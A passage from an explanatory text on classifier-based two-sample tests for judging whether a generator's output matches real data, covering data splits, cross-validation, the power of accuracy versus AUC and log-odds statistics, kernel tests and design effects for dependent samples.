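Under the fuller formula, the best split moves away from equal as the number of dimensions falls. At the sample size that gives 80% power, the best training share is about 49% in 10,000 dimensions, 45% in 200 and about a third in 10. In few dimensions, the classifier learns the direction of the difference from relatively little data, so most of the data should go to the test.

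### Why neural networks may need a different split

The equal split is best for LDA because, when noise dominates, LDA's excess grows as the square root of the training-set size. Neural networks follow no such general law, and Kim and colleagues think that equally precise results for them are unlikely given current understanding. If a network needs many examples before it can detect any difference, its learning curve is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The best split depends on which part of this curve the network can reach with the available data. The network that Bischoff and colleagues trained on too few examples was still on the first flat part, so moving examples from its training set to the test set would not have helped.

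Extra training data can make a classifier worse. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for 28 learning methods on 265 datasets, mostly tables of numbers and categories. About 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that the error rate rose at some point as the training set grew, or that the gains from more data didn't steadily diminish. The share was 27.9% for simple neural networks and 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis, but only 3.0% for random forests and 1.9% for gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

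One such problem is *peaking*, in which the error rate falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the training set grows. For Fisher's classifier the peak is worst when the number of training examples equals the number of dimensions. An equal split in Kim and colleagues' simulation gives 200 training examples in 200 dimensions. Their LDA avoids the problem because it uses the known covariance, but an equal split might be a particularly bad choice for a tester who had to estimate the covariance from the same 200 examples. Kim and colleagues also tested a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the spread of each dimension but ignores correlations. It had nearly the same power as LDA at every split.

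Schmerler and Steinbach, in *c2st*, measured how the accuracy of several classifiers changes with sample size in a two-sample test. They compared two normal distributions in ten dimensions, one twice as spread out as the other, using between 100 and 10,000 examples of each. With more than about 1,000 examples of each, random forests and neural networks levelled off at about 93% accuracy. These classifiers could hardly improve further, because the best possible accuracy is 93.4% if the standard deviations differ by a factor of two. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an example according to the most similar training examples, was still improving at 10,000. They also tested gradient boosting with more than 10 million examples and found that the scores were nearly constant above 100,000.

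Those figures are for a difference that is easy to detect. A good generator's output differs much less from the real data, so the classifier will need more training data before its accuracy levels off. In the LDA formula, the excess reaches 71% of its maximum at a training-set size of $4d/\Delta^2$, so halving the difference between the means quadruples the required size.

Choosing a simpler classifier can reduce the need for training data. According to *Supervised Classification* (2017), simpler classifiers usually improve faster at first but level off earlier. In an extreme case, the training data only adjust a few settings. *Data-Driven Tuning in Kernel Specification Tests* (2025) studies such a test, which uses part of the data to tune a measure of similarity between examples. With 400 test observations, 44 tuning observations gave nearly the same power as 200 in all but one of the simulated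 problems. In that problem, the larger tuning set raised power from 52% to 60%.

### Cross-validation and training-set accuracy

Splitting the data is a serious disadvantage when there is little of it. In *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024), which studies tests of whether two quantities are related, methods that skip training and use all the data for the test did better than some of the splitting methods on small datasets, but the splitting methods did better on large ones.

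*Cross-validation* uses every example for both training and testing. In five-fold cross-validation, the tester divides the data into five parts, trains a classifier on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Every example then gets a held-out prediction from a classifier trained on 80% of the data. These $N$ predictions are not independent, because any two of the five classifiers share most of their training data, and an example that tests one classifier helps to train the other four. The tester therefore can't treat the predictions as $N$ coin tosses and apply the binomial threshold.

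Predictions can be dependent when the tester holds out one example at a time. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each held-out example the label of the most similar other example. If two examples are each other's nearest neighbours, the classifier is either right about both or wrong about both. If all the data came in such pairs, $N$ predictions would contain only as much information as $N/2$ coin tosses. The variance of the accuracy would be twice the binomial value, and a 5%-level test that assumed the binomial variance would reject a perfect generator about 12% of the time.

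The error can also go in the other direction. With equal numbers of real and generated examples, a classifier that always predicts the more common label in its training set has a cross-validated accuracy of 0% when one example is held out at a time. Holding out an example makes its class the less common one, so the classifier predicts the other label.

*The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* shows both errors in simulated brain scans with no real difference between two conditions. A binomial test that counted 15 cross-validation test sets as 15 tosses rejected the null hypothesis in none of 1,000 datasets, although an exact test on 15 fair tosses would reject it in about 18. The binomial test greatly overstated the significance when each block of scans appeared in ten different test sets and the test counted every test set as a new toss.

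Full permutation accounts for the dependence between folds by repeating the entire cross-validation for each shuffle of the labels. The accuracies from shuffled labels then contain the same dependence as the observed accuracy. Shuffling only the test labels is not enough, because every label is also used to train a classifier. With five folds, each shuffle requires training five classifiers instead of one.

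Faster methods need extra assumptions. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) trains and tests on different parts of the data in turn and uses a formula for the threshold. The test is valid if the learning method is stable, meaning roughly that replacing one training example hardly changes the classifier. Stability is hard to verify for a large neural network. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) instead repeats the random split several times and combines the p-values with a method that accounts for their dependence.

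With full permutation, the test can also use accuracy on the training set. Memorization inflates that accuracy, but it also inflates accuracy when the classifier is retrained on shuffled labels, which raises the threshold. Kim and colleagues compared training-set accuracy with held-out accuracy in 200 dimensions with 200 examples per class, using 200 full permutations. Held-out accuracy had slightly higher power for both LDA and naive Bayes. In further simulations with fewer dimensions or smaller samples, training-set accuracy tended to do better. These results are for linear classifiers, which have limited ability to memorize. If a large network reaches 100% accuracy on its training set with both the true and the shuffled labels, a test based on that accuracy has no power.

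### Scarce real data and free generated data

When real data are scarce, extra generated examples help, but only up to a point.

Suppose the test set contains $n_0$ real and $n_1$ generated examples, and the classifier's true accuracies on them are $t_0$ and $t_1$. The two measured accuracies are independent, so the variance of the balanced accuracy is a quarter of the sum of their variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac14\left(\frac{t_0(1-t_0)}{n_0}+\frac{t_1(1-t_1)}{n_1}\right)\approx\frac1{16}\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\right).$$

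The approximation holds for a classifier that is close to chance on both classes. For the required power, $\varepsilon$ has to equal $z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}$ standard deviations, which gives

$$n_0=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{16\,\varepsilon^2}\left(1+\frac{n_0}{n_1}\right).$$

The factor in brackets is 2 when the counts are equal and approaches 1 as the number of generated examples grows. Generating more test examples can therefore at most halve the number of real ones required. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\alpha=0.05$ and 80% power, the numbers are as follows.

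| Generated test examples per real one | Real test examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 309 |
| 2 | 232 |
| 4 | 193 |
| 10 | 170 |
| Unlimited | 155 |

Four generated examples for each real one already provide three quarters of the possible saving.

The limit of one half can fail when the classifier's accuracy differs greatly between the classes. Suppose again that one generated face in five has a third eye, and that the classifier detects these faces perfectly. With unlimited generated faces, the tester knows that 20% of real faces would also have a third eye if the generator were perfect. If none of 14 real faces has one, the p-value is $0.8^{14}=0.044$, so 14 real faces are enough. With equal numbers of real and generated faces, Fisher's exact test needs 33 real faces for 80% power.

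Training also uses up real examples. In the LDA formula, the noise term $4d/n_{\rm tr}$ is a special case of $d(1/n_{0,\rm tr}+1/n_{1,\rm tr})$, where the two counts are the real and generated training examples. Here too, unlimited generated examples can at most halve the number of real ones needed. *LOTTERY* (2026) likewise notes that when a test splits a scarce sample, the classifier learns mostly noise, the threshold becomes unreliable, and enlarging the abundant sample alone can't solve either problem.

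Unequal class sizes also change the best split. A classifier with few real training examples estimates the real mean poorly and puts the boundary in the wrong place. A larger training set partly corrects this. When 90% of the examples belong to one class and there are half as many dimensions as examples, Theorem 6.1 gives a best training share of about 60%.

Dividing the data is easier when the tester can simulate both distributions. *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing* (2022) considers a scientist who has simulators for two competing theories and wants to know which one produced the experimental data. The classifier can then be trained without real data. With enough simulated examples, the number of real ones needed is on the order of $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, where TV is the total variation distance between the two theories' distributions. *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*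 (2023) accordingly uses most of its simulated examples for training. A tester checking a single generator has no simulator for the real distribution, so some of the real examples have to go into the training set.

### Choosing the split with a pilot study

A tester can estimate the learning curve from a small part of the data before deciding how to divide the rest.

1. Set aside some real and generated examples as pilot data.
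2. Train the classifier on several different numbers of pilot examples, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, and measure its accuracy on pilot examples that it has not seen. Repeat this with different random selections and average the results.
3. Fit a curve to the averages, for example $\varepsilon(n_{\rm tr})=\varepsilon_\infty-b\,n_{\rm tr}^{-c}$, where $\varepsilon_\infty$ is the level at which the excess settles.
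4. Find the $n_{\rm tr}$ that maximizes $\varepsilon(n_{\rm tr})\sqrt{N-n_{\rm tr}}$, and calculate the power at that split. If it is too low, collect more data or choose another classifier.
5. Fix the split, the classifier, the significance level and the rejection threshold. Train the final classifier and run the test once.

The final training set can include the pilot examples, but the test set must exclude them because they influenced the choice of classifier and split.

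Suppose that the fitted curve is $\varepsilon=0.04-0.8/\sqrt{n_{\rm tr}}$ and that there are 5,000 examples, including the pilot data. The best split puts about 2,150 in the training set and 2,850 in the test set. The classifier's expected accuracy is then 52.3%, and the power at $\alpha=0.05$ is 78%. An equal split has almost the same power. An 80/20 training/test split raises the expected accuracy to 52.7% but reduces the power to 53%. With a 20/80 split, the power is 59%.

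The main difficulty is that a small excess over chance accuracy is as hard to measure in a pilot study as in the test itself. When accuracy is measured on 1,000 pilot examples, its standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, nearly as large as an excess of 2 points. Repeating the random selections helps only partly, because they reuse the same examples.

Using generated data avoids this problem. The earlier method, which introduces a known error into one of two sets of real examples, also works with two sets of generated ones. The pilot then uses no real data and can be as large as computing time allows. The resulting curve is only a guide, because a classifier may learn faster on generated examples than on real ones, particularly if the generator leaves out complicated detail.

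Extrapolating the curve beyond the pilot sizes is also risky. Yan and colleagues found that standard formulas fit ill-behaved curves considerably worse than well-behaved ones. They also note that choosing between learning methods by extrapolating their curves often works no better than picking the method with the best last measured result. A cautious tester can calculate the power from the excess at the largest pilot size, without counting on further improvement.

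## Choosing a more sensitive statistic than accuracy

Accuracy rounds the classifier's score for each test example to "real" or "generated". Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "generated", so accuracy treats a near guess and a near certainty equally. Other statistics use the order or the size of the scores. Some need far fewer test examples, but how many fewer depends on what is wrong with the generator.

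### The cost of rounding for a small shift

We return to the generator of normally distributed numbers whose mean is too high by a small amount $\Delta$, and set the standard deviation to 1. The tester knows that any error must be an upward shift in the mean, so the classifier does not have to learn the direction. The test set holds $n/2$ real and $n/2$ generated numbers.

With the boundary halfway between the means, the accuracy excess is

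$$\varepsilon=\Phi(\Delta/2)-\tfrac12\approx\frac{\Delta}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The standard deviation of the accuracy is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so the excess equals $\Delta\sqrt n/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or $0.399\,\Delta\sqrt n$, standard deviations.

The tester could instead subtract the mean of the real numbers from the mean of the generated ones. The expected difference is $\Delta$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/n+2/n}=2/\sqrt n$, so the signal is $0.5\,\Delta\sqrt n$ standard deviations. The required sample size depends on the square of this quantity, and the ratio of the squares is

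$$\left(\frac{1/\sqrt{2\pi}}{1/2}\right)^2=\frac{2}{\pi}\approx 0.637.$$

Accuracy therefore needs $\pi/2\approx1.57$ times as many test examples as the difference in means. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, at $\alpha=0.05$ and 80% power, the difference in means needs about 2,470 examples and accuracy about 3,890. The same constant appears with the sign test, which counts how many observations lie above some value but not how far above it they lie.

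### A different constant in high dimensions

Kim and colleagues found a larger loss, but they were comparing whole procedures, including training. On one side was the held-out accuracy of LDA with an equal split. On the other was Hotelling's $T^2$ test, which measures the distance between the two sample means relative to the spread of the data and needs no training set. Both knew the covariance. For $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, with equal classes and means $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the powers are approximately

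$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{N\Delta^2}{\sqrt{32\,d}}-z_{1-\alpha}\right)\ \text{for Hotelling,}\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{N\Delta^2}{\sqrt{32\,\pi\,d}}-z_{1-\alpha}\right)\ \text{for accuracy.}$$

The accuracy test has an efficiency of $1/\sqrt\pi\approx0.564$, so it needs $\sqrt\pi\approx1.77$ times as much data, or 77% more.

This loss comes from splitting the data and from rounding the scores. Suppose the tester trains LDA on half the data and compares the two classes' mean unrounded scores on the other half. The first term in the power formula becomes $N\Delta^2/(8\sqrt d)$, which is smaller than Hotelling's by a factor of $\sqrt2$ because of the split. Rounding the scores reduces the term by a further factor of $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, so the total reduction is by a factor of $\sqrt\pi$. To make up for rounding, the tester needs only 25% more data in this setting, because extra data improve both the learned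 direction and the measurement. If the training set is fixed, the tester needs 57% more test examples.

The difference in power can be large. In Kim and colleagues' simulation with 400 examples in 200 dimensions, the accuracy test detected the smaller shift 22% of the time with an equal split. Their formula for Hotelling's test gives a power of about 48%.

Testers rarely know the covariance and usually have to estimate it. Hotelling's test then loses most of its power as the number of dimensions approaches the number of examples, and beyond that point the statistic is undefined. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared simplified versions of Hotelling's test with the matching simplified classifiers, such as naive Bayes, and found the same factor of $1/\sqrt\pi$. Accuracy loses less power when the distributions have heavier tails than the normal, because a single extreme value can move a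 sample mean a long way but changes only one of the classifier's predictions.

### Small samples and brain scans

Rosenblatt and colleagues argue against using accuracy tests on the small samples common in neuroscience and genetics. In their basic simulation, with 40 examples in 23 dimensions, they compared seven accuracy tests with nine tests that compare the groups directly. The accuracy tests used LDA or a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Some measured accuracy by cross-validation and others on the training set. The direct tests included several versions of Hotelling's $T^2$, tests designed for a shift in only a few dimensions, and two tests for differences of any kind. They set the threshold for every test by shuffling the labels.

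When the means differed by the same amount in every dimension, the direct tests had more power, most clearly for differences of intermediate size. The result was similar with 400 examples in 230 dimensions, and the advantage was smaller for heavy-tailed data. Neither kind of test was clearly better in one setting, where the dimensions were correlated and the shift lay in the direction where the data varied least. Tests that simplified the covariance did badly there, whether or not they used a classifier.

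Rosenblatt and colleagues also analysed brain scans of people who listened to speech and to other sounds. A version of Hotelling's test found 1,232 small regions that responded differently to the two, and an accuracy test found 441, 399 of which Hotelling's test also found. Nobody knows which regions truly respond differently, but both tests used the same shuffling scheme and control of false discoveries, so the longer list probably reflects greater power.

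They propose other causes for accuracy's low power besides its coarse steps. Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for the test. The classifiers may also have had the wrong amount of *regularization*, a restriction that makes a classifier follow the training data less closely. A support vector machine tuned to predict well had less power than one with fixed, much stronger regularization. Their explanation is that predicting well requires estimating the shift well in every dimension, while detecting it only requires getting the largest components right.

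Unlike the coarse steps, the losses of power from splitting and rounding remain at any sample size, as the factor of $\sqrt\pi$ shows. Those two losses and the tuning of the classifier are the parts of this criticism that matter to a tester with thousands of images.

### When a tailored test is possible

Hotelling's test has an advantage in these comparisons because the simulated difference is the kind it was designed to find. In the earlier example of two ten-dimensional normal distributions, one twice as spread out as the other, the best classifier is 93% accurate. But if their means are equal, Hotelling's test rejects about as often as it would for a perfect generator, because it compares only the means.

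Rosenblatt and colleagues reply that direct tests can be flexible too. For example, a tester can add the square of each measurement to the data so that Hotelling's test can detect a difference in spread. That works if the tester suspects such a difference, but few people could write down in advance the features that would reveal a badly drawn hand. Rosenblatt and colleagues accept that a classifier can learn such features when data are plentiful relative to the model's complexity, but doubt that it can with a few dozen examples in many dimensions.

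Kim and colleagues give similar advice. If data are scarce or have little structure, and the tester has a powerful test for a specific difference that matters, they recommend that test. If data are abundant and highly structured, such as photographs of two beetle species, and the possible differences are hard to specify, they recommend a flexible statistic such as a neural network's accuracy. The second case applies to most image generators. But a tester who keeps the classifier can still change how the test uses the classifier's output.

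### Why accuracy can still be nearly optimal

The two-sample accuracy tests that Gerber and colleagues construct reach the best possible rate, although they had suspected that a classifier with only two outputs discards too much information. This means that the number of examples needed grows with the difficulty of the problem as slowly as it does for any test. In some related problems, such as checking discrete data against a fully known distribution, the best rate they could prove for an accuracy test is slightly worse, by logarithmic factors, when the number of possible outcomes is very large. These results are consistent with the losses of 57% and 77%, because a rate ignores constant factors.

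Their Lemma 2 shows which properties of a classifier determine the size of the test set. Let $S$ be the set of examples to which the classifier gives one of its two labels. The *separation* is the difference between the probabilities of $S$ under the two distributions,

$$\mathrm{sep}=|P(S)-Q(S)|,$$

and the *size* is

$$\tau=\min\{P(S)(1-P(S)),\;Q(S)(1-Q(S))\}.$$

The size is near zero if $S$ contains almost nothing or almost everything under at least one of the distributions, and it is at most 1/4. The test compares the share of real test examples in $S$ with the share of generated ones. Both of its error probabilities are at most $\delta$ if

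$$n\ge c\,\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\mathrm{sep}}\left(1+\frac{\tau}{\mathrm{sep}}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant that the lemma doesn't specify. The threshold requires an upper limit on $\tau$ that also holds when the generator is perfect.

The formula reflects two sources of noise. The shares fluctuate by about $\sqrt{\tau/n}$, and when examples in $S$ are rare, a further term of order $1/n$ matters because each example changes a share by $1/n$. The separation must exceed both, so $n$ must be at least of order $\tau/\mathrm{sep}^2$ and of order $1/\mathrm{sep}$. If $S$ contains about half of each distribution, the first requirement dominates, and halving the separation quadruples the required test-set size. If $S$ is so small that $\tau$ is no larger than the separation, halving the separation only doubles the required size.

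A lopsided classifier can therefore be better for testing than a balanced one, even though Gerber and colleagues also prove that there is always a classifier with equal accuracy on both classes and at least half of the largest possible separation. When the separation is small, that classifier's set has a size near 1/4, the worst value.

The advantage is easiest to see when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose there are a million outcomes with similar probabilities, and 10,000 training examples from each distribution. A natural classifier labels an outcome according to the sample in which it appeared more often, and labels ties at random. Nearly all outcomes are ties, because they appeared in neither sample. These random labels put about half of all outcomes in $S$, which adds noise without information. If $S$ contains only the outcomes that appeared more often in the real sample, it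 holds about 1% of the probability. Then $\tau$ is about 0.01 instead of 0.25, and the variance of the comparison is about 25 times smaller.

Leaving out the ties can produce a set that is more probable under the wrong distribution. Suppose the generator spreads its output evenly over $k$ outcomes, while the real data put half their probability evenly on the same $k$ outcomes and half evenly on $2k$ others. In a small real sample, half the observations fall on the shared outcomes, each of which is twice as likely under the generator as under the real distribution. The set of observed real outcomes is then more probable under the generator. Gerber and colleagues avoid this problem by building one set from each sample and using separate data to choose between them.

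### A missing mode: 15,500 test examples or 670

The choice of threshold matters a lot for small sets. Suppose that 2% of real bedroom photographs show bunk beds, and that the generator never produces one but gets everything else right. If the classifier has found this error, and so labels bunk beds real and everything else generated, its true accuracy is 51%. The sample sizes below are for $\alpha=0.05$ and 80% power.

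With coin-flip labels and the binomial threshold, $\varepsilon=0.01$ requires about 15,500 test examples, as before.

With fixed, equal class counts, only the number $K$ of bunk beds among the $n/2$ real test photographs varies. The accuracy is $\tfrac12+K/n$. Since $K$ has mean $0.01n$ and variance $0.0098n$, the test has 80% power against the binomial threshold when

$$0.01\,n-0.822\sqrt n=0.842\sqrt{0.0098\,n}.$$

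The solution is $\sqrt n=90.6$, or about 8,200 test examples. The accuracy now varies much less than it would under a binomial distribution, but the threshold is still based on the full binomial variance.

Fisher's exact test removes that allowance. It takes the total number of bunk beds in the test set, $K$, as given and computes the probability that all of them would be real if the generator were perfect. Each bunk bed would then be equally likely to come from either class, so this probability is about $2^{-K}$. The p-value is about 0.06 for four bunk beds and about 0.03 for five, so the test rejects with five or more. A sample of 335 real photographs has an 80% chance of containing at least five bunk beds, so the tester needs 670 test examples in total, 23 times fewer than with coin-flip labels and the binomial threshold.

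The studentized test is unreliable with such small counts. It would reject the null hypothesis if the test set contained three real bunk beds and no generated ones, even though three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way with probability 1/4, and all land in the suspected direction with probability 1/8.

The exact test's advantage grows as the mode becomes rarer, because for a mode with share $\pi$ it needs a number of examples proportional to $1/\pi$, while the binomial test needs a number proportional to $1/\pi^2$. For a mode with 0.1% of the data, the exact test needs about 13,400 examples and the binomial test about 6.2 million. The same numbers apply, with the classes exchanged, to an unmistakable artefact in 0.1% of the generator's output. The earlier figure of 6.2 million faces to detect an occasional third eye was therefore due to the binomial threshold, and the exact test needs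 only about 13,400.

These small numbers depend on how the classifier labels the other 98% of photographs. The ideal score for an ordinary bedroom is 0.505, because the generator produces such bedrooms slightly too often. A trained network's scores will scatter around that value, and with a cut-off of 1/2 it may label about half of the ordinary bedrooms real. It would then label 51% of real photographs and 50% of generated ones correctly. The accuracy excess falls to 0.005, the set $S$ contains about half of all photographs, and the tester needs about 61,800 test examples with any of the three thresholds. If the tester moves the cut-off so that the classifier labels only bunk beds real, the number falls back to 670. The tester has to choose the cut-off on training data, because choosing it on the test set would make the p-value too small.

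### Using the order of the scores

A rank statistic such as the AUC, the chance that a generated example scores higher than a real one, needs no cut-off because it depends only on the order of the scores. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) notes that the AUC measured on a sample is a rescaled version of the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic. Its chance value is 1/2 whatever the class sizes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses it in a classifier two-sample test for that reason, and also reports that it may give more power than accuracy.

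For a small normal shift $\Delta$, the AUC is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt2)$, which exceeds 1/2 by about $\Delta/(2\sqrt\pi)$. If the generator is perfect and the classes are equal in size, the standard deviation of the measured AUC is about $1/\sqrt{3n}$. The shift therefore raises the AUC by $0.489\,\Delta\sqrt n$ standard deviations, compared with $0.5\,\Delta\sqrt n$ for the difference in means and $0.399\,\Delta\sqrt n$ for accuracy. For the same power, the AUC needs only 5% more test examples than the difference in means, and a third fewer than accuracy.

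Bansal and colleagues build their conformal test on the same idea. They score each example by how real it looks to the classifier. For each generated test example, they draw a calibration set of $m$ real examples and find the share that look less real than the generated one. The example's *conformal p-value* is this share with a random adjustment that makes it continuous. If $m=9$ and two of the nine real examples look less real, the p-value is $(2+\xi)/10$, where $\xi$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

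If the generator is perfect, the generated example is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so its p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. This holds for any classifier, however bad, as long as its training ends before the test. If the generator is flawed and the classifier has learned to partly distinguish generated examples from real ones, generated examples tend to rank low and their p-values tend to fall below 1/2. With many calibration examples, the average p-value is one minus the AUC.

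The test has two versions. The uniform version draws a fresh calibration set for each generated example and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the p-values are uniform. Its false-alarm rate is correct at every sample size. The multiple version compares all generated examples with one shared calibration set and tests whether the average p-value is below 1/2. It is essentially a rank-sum test with its own estimate of the variance, and its guarantee holds only for large samples. A tester who wants an exact guarantee from a single set of real examples can shuffle the test labels and recompute the AUC.

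In the earlier example with two bell-shaped distributions 0.5 apart, the accuracy test lost power when the classifier's boundary moved. Moving the boundary shifts every score by the same amount without changing their order, so the conformal test keeps its full power. Rotating the boundary does change the order. With 500 examples from each distribution and a rotation of 75 degrees, the power is about 64% for AUC and 49% for accuracy. At 90 degrees, the scores contain no information about the difference, and both tests reject only at the false-alarm rate.

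Bansal and colleagues also prove that the average p-value changes only gradually as the classifier's estimate of the density ratio gets worse. The proof assumes that the true ratio is not nearly constant over a large part of the data. A missing mode violates this assumption because the ratio is constant outside the mode.

### The gravitational-lensing results

Bansal and colleagues' most realistic experiment comes from astronomy. The gravity of a massive object can distort the image of a galaxy behind it, and a generator produces undistorted images that could explain the observed one. They varied the generator from exact (bias 0) to fully biased (bias 1) and repeated each test 50 times at $\alpha=0.05$. The table gives the power with a well-trained classifier.

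| Bias | Accuracy | Multiple version, one shared calibration set | Uniform version, 50 real examples per generated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 24% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 50% | 66% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.8 and above | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ranking helps most at intermediate bias. At a bias of 0.8 or more, every test detects the error in every repetition, and at 0.5 the uniform version is barely ahead of accuracy. With 50 repetitions, the standard errors at a bias of 0.7 are about 6 percentage points for accuracy and 4 for the multiple version, so the 16-point gap is a little over twice its standard error if the results are independent. The gap at 0.6 is similar, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

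In a second experiment, they kept the generator fully biased and weakened the classifier by mixing its parameters with random ones. At a mixing level of 0.8, accuracy had 40% power, the multiple version 74% and the uniform version 86%. At 0.9 the figures were 14%, 30% and 16%, and at 0.95 they were 6%, 16% and 2%. When the classifier is nearly random, the uniform version has no advantage over accuracy, and the multiple version has only a small advantage.

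The uniform version also needs 50,000 real examples to test 1,000 generated ones with 50 calibration examples each, while accuracy and the multiple version need 1,000. Some of its extra power therefore comes from the extra data. In this application a simulator can easily supply the real examples, but a tester with a limited collection of photographs can't get that many, so the fair comparison for most generators is between accuracy and the multiple version.

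### No statistic is best for every error

A rank statistic such as the AUC depends on the order of all the examples, including those that contain no information. Suppose again that the generator never produces bunk beds, and that the classifier ranks bunk beds as the most real but orders all other bedrooms at random. The AUC is then $0.02+0.98/2=0.51$, and detecting this excess of 0.01 over chance takes about 20,600 test examples. That is a third as many as accuracy requires with a cut-off of 1/2, but 31 times as many as the exact test requires with a cut-off that isolates the bunk beds.

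The next table compares the three statistics for this error and for a shift in the mean. For the shift, the classifier orders the examples perfectly.

| Statistic | Mean off by 0.1 standard deviations | Missing mode with 2% of the real data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, cut-off at 1/2 | 3,900 | 61,800 |
| AUC | 2,600 | 20,600 |
| Share in the most real-looking 2%, exact threshold | about 23,000 | 670 |

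A statistic that focuses on the extreme scores is very good at detecting rare, obvious errors but poor at detecting a slight shift that affects every example. The AUC is a reasonable compromise if the tester expects diffuse errors, but a statistic based on the extremes is better if the tester is worried that the generator misses modes.

### Using the size of the scores

The log-odds of a score $f$ is $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$. It is close to zero when $f$ is near 1/2 and large in magnitude when $f$ is near 0 or 1. If the scores are accurate and the classes are balanced, the log-odds equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions uses the sum of these logarithms over the sample. For a normal shift, the log-odds is a linear function of the data, so comparing its average in the two classes loses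 no power relative to testing the difference in means of the data.

Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2023) developed this approach further for particle physics in *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing*. Their method trains a classifier to tell observed data from a large reference sample, and uses the classifier's log-odds to calculate how much better the learned distribution fits the data than the reference does. It trains and tests on the same data. It sets the threshold by repeating the whole procedure on many artificial datasets drawn from the reference distribution.

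One benchmark adds an average of ten unusual events to 2,000 ordinary ones. These events can raise accuracy by at most a quarter of a percentage point, and the accuracy test detected them no more often than it raised false alarms. The log-odds method had good power, because a few very large log-odds can outweigh thousands of values near zero.

That comparison changed several things at once, including the split of the data, so Grosso and colleagues also ran one that kept their own training procedure and changed only the statistic. Accuracy and AUC again failed when the anomaly was a small fraction of the data, even with the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy. Training on half the data and testing on the other half also reduced sensitivity, by about as much as discarding half the data.

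The order reversed in one benchmark, on monitoring a particle detector, where accuracy and AUC beat the log-odds statistic. Grosso and colleagues don't fully understand why, but they suspect that the much smaller dataset kept the classifier from learning the density ratio accurately. An inaccurate ratio would hurt the log-odds statistic more than AUC, because the log-odds statistic depends on the size of the scores and AUC depends only on their order.

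The approach suits generators well because the generator can supply both the large reference sample and the artificial datasets used to set the threshold. All the real data can then go into a single comparison. The main drawback is computing time, because every artificial dataset requires training a new classifier.

### Kernel tests and later methods

Kernel tests are an older alternative. A *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two examples are, and the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the samples. A simple kernel gives two examples similarity 1 when both lie in a set $S$ and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, the MMD test compares how often the two samples fall in $S$, and the squared MMD equals the squared separation in Gerber and colleagues' lemma.

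A test with a standard kernel needs no training set, but the kernel may depend on the wrong features. In the lensing experiment, Bansal and colleagues included a test that combines several kernels and doesn't split the data, so it used the training examples as well as the test examples. Its power against the fully biased generator was still only 28%, while the accuracy test detected that generator every time.

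In 2020 Liu and colleagues introduced a *deep kernel*, in which a neural network learns the measure of similarity from part of the data. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) rescales the MMD by a measure of how concentrated the two distributions are. The rescaled MMD had higher average power than the unscaled MMD for all four kernels tested, including the deep kernel.

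*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) describes a test with no training stage. The test constructs a gradual path from one sample to the other by mixing pairs of examples and adding noise. If the two distributions are the same, the path looks the same in both directions, so the blend a quarter of the way along should match the blend three quarters of the way along. The test measures the difference between two such mirrored blends and sets its threshold by shuffling the labels. English and colleagues report that it matches or outperforms the best kernel tests. They also prove that it reaches the best possible rate, but the proof requires the difference between the densities to have a smoothness greater than three quarters of the number of dimensions, which is roughly 588 derivatives for a 784-pixel image. The false-alarm guarantee holds without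 this condition.

A tester who already has a classifier can compare statistics in the pilot study with little extra work. The tester can plant an error in one of two sets of generated examples, train the classifier, and calculate accuracy, AUC, the count beyond an extreme cut-off and the average log-odds from the same scores. Repeating this with several planted errors gives an estimate of each statistic's power against each error. The tester then fixes the statistic, and any cut-off it needs, before scoring the real test set.

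## Allowing for dependent samples and repeated tests

The sample size in the power formulas is the number of independent test examples, which is often smaller than the total number of examples in a generated dataset. For example, a tester may draw ten images from each text prompt, or a physics simulation may produce each state by slightly changing the previous one. Real datasets can have the same problem if they include near-duplicates, such as several photographs of one bedroom.

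### The design effect

Suppose that the test set consists of groups of $m$ examples, such as the outputs for one prompt. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the classifier being right about one example and being right about another in the same group. If a single call has variance $\sigma^2$, the number of correct calls in a group has variance

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

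The factor $1+(m-1)\rho$ is called the *design effect*. The number of examples must grow by this factor for the test to keep the power it would have with independent examples. With ten outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is $1+9\times0.1=1.9$, so detecting $\varepsilon=0.05$ takes about 1,170 examples instead of 617.

The table gives the factor for groups of ten. The last column gives the false-alarm rate when a tester ignores the dependence and uses the binomial threshold at $\alpha=0.05$.

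| Correlation $\rho$ | Design effect | Examples needed instead of 617 | False-alarm rate if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 673 | 6% |
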